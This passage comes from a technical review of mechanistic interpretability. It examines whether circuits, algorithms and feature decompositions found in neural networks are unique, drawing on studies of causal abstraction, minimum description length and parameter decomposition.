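Some of this abundance comes from weak tests. A circuit for XOR has to be right on only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise. The circuits also didn't have to be minimal, so some may differ only in parts that do nothing. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation. When they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so it might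 have fewer alternative explanations for each one. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Redundancy in language models

Researchers can find several circuits for one behaviour because the network really has redundant paths, because they analysed it differently, or because they used different samples of prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for real redundancy in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained a mask to find a circuit in GPT-2 that identifies indirect objects when all edges outside it are set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from that circuit.

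The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, which is about twice the overlap expected between two random sets of edges of the same sizes. Over 20 runs with the penalty, average accuracy was 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

However, the few edges these circuits share seem to account for much of their accuracy. When Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits, the 11 remaining edges still gave the right name over 90% of the time, and three of those edges alone reached 87%. These three form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and a late attention head to the output. When the researchers excluded them from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

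Chen and colleagues reply that no single edge in this core is necessary. Ablating any one of the three in the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, though ablating any two lowers it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. They also split the prompts by the order of the names and found good circuits for each order that don't use the core. This is evidence of some redundancy, but not of many independent mechanisms for the whole task, since those should have kept accuracy high after the loss of two edges.

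They also prove that, under certain assumptions, different circuits with little overlap must exist. If the network is roughly linear near its usual activations, the evidence for an answer is a sum of contributions from individual edges. Even 30 edges have over a billion subsets, which means many have nearly the same sum. If the model scores the right answer well above the alternatives, small differences between these sums don't change the answer. But the full model doesn't necessarily rely on a subset that works when everything else is switched off. To test whether it does, researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and together in the full model.

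Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied redundancy among individual neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz instead chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

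The questions had two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intervention replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer in this example is Simba. Changing all 12 neurons made the models prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Changing a few of the 12 was usually enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer.

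Such alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this finding is tentative, but it is plausible because the neurons' effects in these models were roughly additive. If each of 12 neurons lowers the preference by 1, any four can reverse a preference of 3.5, and the 12 can be split into three separate sets of four. Reversing a preference of 6.5 takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Whether a group of neurons looks unique therefore depends partly on how large a change the test requires.

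### The analyst's choices

The same neurons can look important or irrelevant depending on how they are ablated. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons were nearly constant across questions. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

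In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices together: the discovery objective, the ablation, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair shared 4% of their edges.

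Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short description like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Two analysts choosing settings at random would file different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description (41%) was of a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next (28%) was of a small circuit mostly in the late layers. Agreeing on the metric reduced disagreement the most, but only to 59%.

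Much of the disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, looking only at which layers dominated, the descriptions differed 27% of the time. Random circuits differed 38% of the time, so the methods do better than chance, but two analysts would still often disagree about where the behaviour happens.

A stricter objective can make circuits overlap more. Chen and colleagues used one mask-training method with two different objectives. When circuits only had to give the right answer, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, that figure rose to 34%. The stricter objective rules out circuits that reach the right answer but otherwise behave differently from the model. Training on more functions similarly reduced the number of explanations in the Boolean networks.

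### Sampling noise and certified circuits

Circuits can also differ when only the prompts change and every setting stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so after A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. In each model, they ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands and for a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits in total.

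Two circuits from different samples of the same frequency band shared 79% of their edges in the smallest model and 38% in the largest. Circuits from different bands shared almost as many, 76% and 37%. So a circuit for rare words and one for common words would show large differences, but most of these would also appear between circuits from two samples of rare words. Redundancy adds to the variation between samples, because when several paths can do the same job, small differences in the sample can determine which one ACDC keeps.

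Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy for this kind of noise. Their method makes many copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability p. It runs the same circuit-finding algorithm on every copy and counts how often each component appears. A component is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and certified as outside it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With high statistical confidence, certified decisions stay the same after up to

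r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, for instance, r is 4. In tests on GPT-2, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee applies to one algorithm with fixed settings, so another analyst could certify a different circuit by using a different ablation. It also doesn't reveal redundancy. In the two-path example, if the algorithm keeps A on half the copies and B on the other half, the method certifies neither. If the algorithm always tests A first, it discards A every time, and the method certifies B without showing that A would also have worked.

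### Could many circuits be one mechanism?

However, different circuits may be the same mechanism described in too much detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues defend this view for their copying task. They took the edges that ACDC found for only one frequency band and added them to the edges common to all conditions. In each model, the accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. These edges include the attention heads that earlier research had linked to copying.

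The same tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. Direct ablations showed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for copying and recall shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one task did not help with the other.

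Another of their tests is less convincing. They swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and the models' answers followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But in three of the five models, the swap worked best at the last layer, where the activation may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could also pass this test if each had already reached an answer.

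Mahale rejects the reply for indirect object identification, arguing that circuits for the same mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and found an average of 0.015. Poor circuits partly explain the low average, since about a third had only ten edges and the smallest were barely better than guessing. But kappa was below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

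Yet a kappa near zero doesn't show that two circuits use different mechanisms. Two damaged copies of one mechanism may fail on different prompts because they have lost different parts. The copying circuits seem to be an example. In the four larger models, their average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, so pairs would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts if their errors were unrelated. This is close to the 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. By Mahale's standard, these circuits would probably not count as interchangeable either, although they share a core and their edges transfer between conditions.

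The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. The evidence for one mechanism is good when the circuits come from one algorithm with fixed settings and perform well. Mahale's circuits come from many settings, and about half were selected with a metric called comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much removing it hurts the model, not by how well the circuit works alone. Running the same transfer tests on the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection would show whether they share a mechanism too.

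A coarser description also includes many edges that the algorithm never selected. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions solved the copying task only about 12% of the time on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the components involved, accuracy rose to about 97%. The circuits therefore seem to agree on a nearly complete mechanism at the level of components, but only because of the added edges.

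Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this trade-off on six tasks in five language models. They built a separate circuit for each prompt and combined the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, 89% of the parts in a typical prompt's circuit belonged to this common set. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so identifying them explained little about how the model performed any one task.

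The results reversed when the parts were individual neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit did 29 percentage points more damage than ablating another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit belonged to the common set, so the circuits were specific to a task but not stable across its prompts.

Even at the coarser level, the circuits depended on the method. Two attribution methods applied to the same task gave circuits that shared 23% of their components, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits that shared 56%. Li and Subramani also tried SAE units in one model, Gemma 2 2B, hoping that features would be both specific to a task and common to its prompts. The resulting circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more stable from prompt to prompt.

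## Whether a network implements a single algorithm

Two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same steps. To check, researchers compare the network with an algorithm whose variables are quantities such as "the sum of the first two numbers" instead of heads or neurons. The leading framework, causal abstraction, maps the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables and requires that changing a state affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods as special cases of this framework. If each network matched only one algorithm, that algorithm would be a canonical description of it, even if the network's circuits were not unique.

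### Swapping values between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and we suspect that it computes x + y first. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test this kind of hypothesis with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, replace the activation at a chosen location with the one from a second input, and let the network finish. They then make the corresponding swap in the hypothesized algorithm, which here means replacing the value of x + y, and compare the two outputs.

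Let the first input be (1, 2, 3) and the second (5, 7, 9). If the location holds x + y, the swap should change the answer from 6 to 5 + 7 + 3 = 15. If the algorithm instead adds y and z first, swapping that partial sum should give 1 + 7 + 9 = 17, and if it adds x and z first, the result should be 16. With (4, 5, 6) as the second input, as in Geiger and colleagues' illustration, all three algorithms give 12, so a full test covers every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

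Networks rarely store a variable in its own group of neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations, swap some coordinates of the result and undo the map. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible, and normally allows only rotations.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, and ran this search at all 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet merged them. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so z cannot affect how it processes y.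 But no partial sum fitted perfectly, and they conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They propose describing the model by a combination of algorithms, with the input determining which one applies.

One algorithm, whose only internal variable was the total x + y + z, fit perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, where the model had not yet added the numbers. Swapping enough of the activation replaces all three numbers at once, which has the same effect on the answer as swapping their total. A perfect score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

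### Matching any network to any algorithm

The problem becomes much worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map can then match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
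- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The proof builds the map in two steps, starting with the activations that actually occur. There are countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give any two activations different values in every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole input and so determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

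The second step covers the combinations of coordinates that arise only through swaps. To undo the map, we must send each combination to an activation, and we are free to choose one that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. Uncountably many unused activations lead to each answer, so we can choose a different one for each combination.

In the addition example, a swap combines a coordinate from (5, 7, 9) with the remaining coordinates from (1, 2, 3). To match the algorithm that adds x and y first, we map this combination to an activation that makes the network output 15. To match the one that adds y and z first, we map it to an activation that makes the network output 17. We use the same network in both cases and change only the map, which works as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers.

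Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. In one task, indirect object identification, the algorithm's internal variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the answers must have come from the trained map. The theorem does not cover these random models, because they violate its last assumption by answering wrongly when nothing is swapped.

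The second task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted a small trained network much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps, so it is not clear evidence of where the network performs the computation. Untrained networks reached over 80%. However, an algorithm that first copies one of the objects stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain the information. Training can therefore fail to find a perfect map even when one exists.

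### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks existed. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, which is how its parts are related, not what they are like in themselves. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that any collection with enough members has any structure we like. For example, we can order three stones by listing which comes before which, and that list is itself a relation among the stones. So if we know only that some relation with a given structure exists, we know only how many things there are. To know more, we have to restrict which relations count.

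Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in 1988. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, and a rock is in a slightly different physical condition at each of four successive moments. If we label the first and third conditions A and the second and fourth B, the rock has followed the automaton's rules. By this standard, ordinary objects implement every automaton of this kind.

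David Chalmers replied that an object implements an automaton only if it would also have moved to the right state had it been in a different state or received a different input. The labels on the rock don't ensure this, because they match only the one sequence of states that actually occurred. Chalmers also required that when an automaton's state has several components, each correspond to a separate part of the object, with matching causal relations between the parts.

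Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the 2025 theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's argument. The theorem defeats the counterfactual part of Chalmers's reply, because interchange interventions test what would have happened, and the constructed map passes all of these tests.

The requirement of separate parts still limits which algorithms match a network only if something other than the algorithm determines what the parts are. In the theorem, every variable has its own coordinate, but the map creates these coordinates, and each one contains the whole input. If each variable had to match a group of neurons, swaps would act directly on the network's parts, and the map could not supply the answers. But this would rule out variables that the network spreads over many neurons. The requirement of correct behaviour also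 still limits the match, since the theorem matches a network only to algorithms that give the same answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network implements all these algorithms, because in principle each map gives perfect control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such claim explains much. Either way, the claim that a network uses one algorithm and not another depends on restricting which maps are allowed, as Newman's objection would suggest.

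### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The most common restriction is to linear maps. Its main justification is that each layer receives the previous layer's output through weight matrices, so a later layer can easily use a linearly represented variable. The restriction also rules out the lookup table in the proof. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which began to improve around training step 3,000. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this pattern into a formal argument for linearity, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

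Linear maps may also miss variables that a network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, although in 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

Requiring linearity does not make the algorithm unique either. Suppose a layer stores x, y and z in three separate coordinates, and the next step adds all three at once. We can rotate the first two coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one is proportional to x + y and the other to x − y. Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (5, 7, 9). If we replace the first input's x + y with the second's, x + y becomes 12 and x − y stays at −1. Undoing the rotation gives (5.5, 6.5, 3), and the network outputs 15, which matches the 12 + 3 predicted by the algorithm that adds x and y first. That algorithm therefore fits perfectly, although the network never computes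 x + y separately. The same swap gives 17 for y + z and 16 for x + z, so the other two orders of addition fit perfectly too.

We can expose the mistake by testing whether x can be swapped alone. At this layer it can, which would be impossible if the network had already merged x and y. So a good fit for x + y is evidence of a partial sum only where x and y no longer fit separately.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling failure, in which a linear map connects two unrelated directions. Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The model uses only n to choose the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1).

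The linear map that sends (g, n) to (g + n, g) turns the activations for "man" and "woman" into (−2, −1) and (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate for "man" with the one for "woman" gives (0, −1). Undoing the map then gives g = −1 and n = 1, so the model chooses a plural verb. The swap makes the model appear to use gender to decide between "is" and "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation. They found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates.

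They also found a map for a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. A swap could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if the one had not been carried. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so the small drop alone doesn't prove that these dimensions are normally unused. However, the same information about carrying could shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable should not do.

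### Maps that are simple or generalise

Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but prefer simple ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while one-layer and two-layer maps did so only later. The complexity of the map needed therefore reveals something about what the model has learned. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. They had the same problem with probes, where a powerful classifier can learn a task that the network does not perform, and proposed several measures without settling on one. Preferring simple maps also does not rule out the examples above, since a 45-degree rotation and a linear change to two coordinates are both very simple.

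One could instead require a map to work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard justify this by arguing that an algorithm, like other explanations, should predict what will happen beyond the cases already tested. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and we explain this by a general ability to judge sameness, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well. They also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle new versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

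This requirement excludes some spurious maps. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map for indirect objects failed when they used different names for training and testing. The same kind of map had worked on unseen prompts with familiar names, so the result depends on how new the inputs are. The map from gender to verb number also worked on sentences outside its training set, and the rotations for addition work for all numbers. Testing generalisation is therefore a good way to detect lookup tables, but several simple algorithms can still pass. Méloux and colleagues had already found more than one algorithm that fitted the same toy network.

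### Which differences between algorithms can tests detect?

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the available tests can distinguish, rather than claiming to have found the single true one. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, in the addition example, swapping x alone can distinguish a stored sum from two separate numbers, but swapping only x + y cannot.

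They also rank causal questions by the evidence they need. Correlations show that a variable can be read from the activations. Interventions show what happens when we change the variable on the prompts tested, but they don't show that it is the only mechanism or that the effect extends to other prompts. Saying what would have happened on one prompt requires still stronger assumptions.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying it. They count two algorithms as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them, but which networks implement an algorithm depends on its level of detail and the maps allowed between network and algorithm. If the algorithm is a full description of one network and only one map is allowed, only that network implements it. If the algorithm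 has no internal steps and every map is allowed, all networks with the same outputs implement it.

Their test makes variants of each network by changing parts that its circuit does not use. It then checks whether one network's activations are as similar to those of the other network's variants as to those of its own variants, up to a linear transformation. A score near 1 means the test cannot distinguish the networks, and a score near 0 means it can.

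Sun and Toneva first tried it on detecting whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, a task with known algorithms. They wrote four programs that sort the list and two that count its entries, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The score was high for networks running the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So networks that behave almost identically can run different algorithms, and a suitable test can detect the difference.

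The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. On indirect object identification, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could by themselves make their activations similar. The test also needs a circuit for each model to make the variants, so its results may depend on which of several possible circuits the researchers choose.

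## Choosing the decomposition with the shortest description

If several decompositions fit a network equally well, we could choose the simplest. The minimum description length principle turns this idea into a calculation. To describe a set of activations to someone, we send a dictionary and then a code for each activation. The description length is the total number of bits:

description length = bits for the dictionary + bits for the codes.

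The best decomposition is the one with the shortest total description among those that reconstruct the activations accurately enough. This rules out the trivial dictionary with one atom for every activation, because sending all those atoms would take too many bits. Unless two decompositions tie for shortest, this criterion picks a single one, but which one it picks depends on how we count the bits.

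### Eight colours and eight shapes

Suppose every input shows one of 8 colours and one of 8 shapes, and its activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A dictionary of 16 atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, reconstructs every activation exactly with two atoms active at a time. So does a dictionary of 64 atoms, one for each combination of colour and shape, with one atom active at a time.

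A plain index code identifies each active atom by its number. Picking one of 16 atoms takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the smaller dictionary needs 8 bits per input for its two active atoms. The larger dictionary needs 6 bits to pick one of its 64 atoms, which saves 2 bits per input, but it has 48 more vectors to describe. If each vector takes 1,000 bits, the saving offsets the extra 48,000 bits after 24,000 inputs. For the same network, the shortest description therefore uses colours and shapes with 20,000 inputs, and combinations with 30,000.

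The plain code also wastes bits by sending the two active atoms in a definite order, when the order doesn't matter. There are 120 unordered pairs of 16 atoms, so identifying a pair takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits. A code that uses the fact that each input has exactly one colour and one shape needs only 6 bits, 3 for the colour and 3 for the shape.

| Code | 16 atoms, bits per input | 64 atoms, bits per input | When the 16 atoms are shorter |
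|---|---|---|---|
| Plain index | 8 | 6 | Up to 24,000 inputs |
| Unordered pairs | 6.9 | 6 | Up to about 53,000 inputs |
| One colour and one shape | 6 | 6 | Always |

The example assumes that each colour or shape is either present or absent. If the strengths of colour and shape varied separately, as Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires of features, a single atom for "blue square" could not reconstruct every blue square.

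### Can a universal code settle the matter?

The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because any program in one language will run in another if we add an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the data. With enough data, the choice of language therefore has almost no effect on the number of bits per input. In the example, a program can encode once that every input has one colour and one shape, and then save 2 bits on every input.

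But this doesn't settle which dictionary is right. A program can produce the 64 vectors by storing 16 and adding each colour to each shape. Both descriptions then consist of 16 vectors, a short rule and 6 bits per input. Their lengths differ only by the lengths of the rules, and a change of language could easily reverse such a small difference. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest description only slightly, but it can change which description is shortest and what its parts are. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all data, so in practice researchers have to choose a more limited code.

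### Description length and sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs. They estimate the length of one code as L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active units, D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits per coefficient. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 units, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

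They also consider a dictionary with an atom for every possible text of 128 tokens, and report a description length of 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits; the published figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a smaller margin, and it leaves 7% of the variance unexplained while the alternatives are exact.

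These figures leave out the dictionary because its length is fixed, while the total length of the codes grows with the data. But if only the codes count, we could give a far shorter description by sending the text itself, at no more than 16 bits per token, and letting the receiver run GPT-2 to compute the activations, though this would not explain them. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such descriptions by separately requiring that a person can understand each feature on its own and add the explanations together.

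With that requirement, the criterion gave sensible results on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs learned features that resembled whole digits, and SAEs with more active units learned small fragments.

Minimizing description length can also discourage feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present in half of all inputs, independently of each other. Coding them separately takes 2 bits per input. Splitting them into "A only", "B only" and "both" is sparser but takes 2.43 bits. If A and B are still each present in half of all inputs but occur together in 45%, the split version is shorter, at 1.57 bits. These differences depend on coding each feature separately. In the second case, a code that sends A first and uses it to predict B takes 1.47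 bits, and a code that uses the dependence between the split features takes the same.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code of this kind for hierarchies that encodes "bird" only when "animal" is active. This code is always shorter than one that treats "bird" and "other animal" as separate features. Minimising description length can therefore favour nested features, whereas the usual sparsity penalty never does.

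### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even with the best code, a short description of the activations may be the wrong goal. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest defining features of the activations as those that give the shortest description of a layer's activations, and features of the model as those that give the simplest description of its whole computation.

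The decomposition with the shortest description can differ from the one the model uses, because data contain patterns that the model doesn't use. Suppose the inputs (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated. With enough data, the shortest description gives each input's position along the curve, which takes one number instead of two, even though the model doesn't use the curve.

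Conversely, a model can use a direction that doesn't stand out in its activations. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The only direction that matters to the output is the one given by the output weights, and an SAE or principal component analysis of the activations will probably miss it. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations reveals this direction, as one commenter noted, but the gradient depends on what the model does after this layer, which is the information Chughtai and Bushnaq say is missing.

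Chughtai and Bushnaq also discuss a smaller version of the colour example, with two colours and two shapes. Both dictionaries then have four atoms. Under a plain index code, the combinations take 2 bits per input and the separate features take 4, so the combinations give the shorter description with any amount of data, even if later layers read colour and shape separately. A code built around one colour and one shape would make the two descriptions equally long. They call this cheating, because nothing in the activations shows that this code matches the model's computation.

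Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If every input contained three colours and three shapes in all nine pairings, a dictionary of combinations would need nine active atoms, while a dictionary of separate features would need only six. But the model might still compute with the combinations, as Chughtai and Bushnaq point out in the discussion below the post.

Some commenters replied that interventions can show whether a feature belongs to the model, since changing it should change the output in the expected way. This is useful evidence, but a direction that is only close to the model's own feature can also pass this test. Another commenter argued that the difference between "red square" and "red" plus "square" is harmless, because if we know the effects of "red square" and "red circle", we can work out the effect of "red" and so still learn which concepts the model represents.

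Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that the same defence would work for neurons, which also contain all the model's features in some combination. Finding the right combination is the whole task. The commenter's point is good for someone who only wants to know whether a model represents redness, but it doesn't help identify a canonical set of parts, since it allows for several. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that their examples are not conclusive, which is why they put "may" in the title.

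### Decomposing the weights

One of the remedies they suggest is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. The components must meet three demands:

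- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible to process any one input.
- Each is simple, meaning that it involves few weight matrices and has low rank in each. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

Requiring the parts to add up to the weights does not determine a unique decomposition. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged. We can split its matrix into one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into two parts that each copy the input's component along one diagonal. If only one of the numbers is nonzero at a time, each input needs one part in the first decomposition and both parts in the second. Requiring as few parts as possible for each input therefore selects the first.

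APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps the k most important, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD finds the right components only for a very narrow range of settings, even in toy models. The analyst also has to choose k in advance, as with a TopK SAE.

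Bushnaq and colleagues' method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one parts and trains a second network to predict each part's importance g, from 0 to 1, for each input. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes g down. A part can therefore have a low g only if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged, whichever other unimportant parts are removed with it. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model tested, including two that APD could not handle. Bushnaq and colleagues knew these mechanisms in advance, so they could check the results and see which rank-one parts belonged together.

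Other methods change what the parts have to reproduce. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Local Loss Landscape Decomposition looks for sparsely active directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs.

### Why parts must be removable in any combination

The colour example shows why SPD tests so many combinations. Let red, blue, square and circle be perpendicular directions of length one, and let each activation be the sum of its colour and its shape. A later layer reads along the red direction, so it outputs 1 for red inputs and 0 for blue ones. We can split this reading direction into two:

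red = ½(red + square − circle) + ½(red − square + circle).

The first part gives 1 for a red square and 0 for a red circle, and the second does the reverse. The parts look like detectors for red squares and red circles, although the layer only detects red. For a blue square, they give ½ and −½, which cancel.

If we only require that all unneeded parts can be removed together, the split is as good as the original, since it also needs one part for red inputs and none for blue. But removing just one of the two parts for a blue square changes the output from 0 to ½ or −½. If we instead require that any subset of the unneeded parts can be removed, both parts count as needed for blue inputs, so we prefer the original description because it uses fewer parts.

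### From toy models to a language model

Random removals can miss the most damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) added a search for these combinations during training and applied the resulting method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 rank-one parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

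VPD seems to avoid the growth in features that occurs when SAEs get larger. When the researchers made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. For comparison, they trained transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, and found that the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

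They also looked for splitting directly, by measuring the share of parts with more than one close match in a larger decomposition. This share was 2.7% for VPD and 57% for one type of transcoder. The comparison is less convincing because VPD parts often have no close match in another run.

The decomposition is also far from exact. Keeping only the parts that VPD marks as important raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the model had reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. Searching longer for damaging removals also turns up much worse ones, with the divergence between the original and altered outputs rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320.

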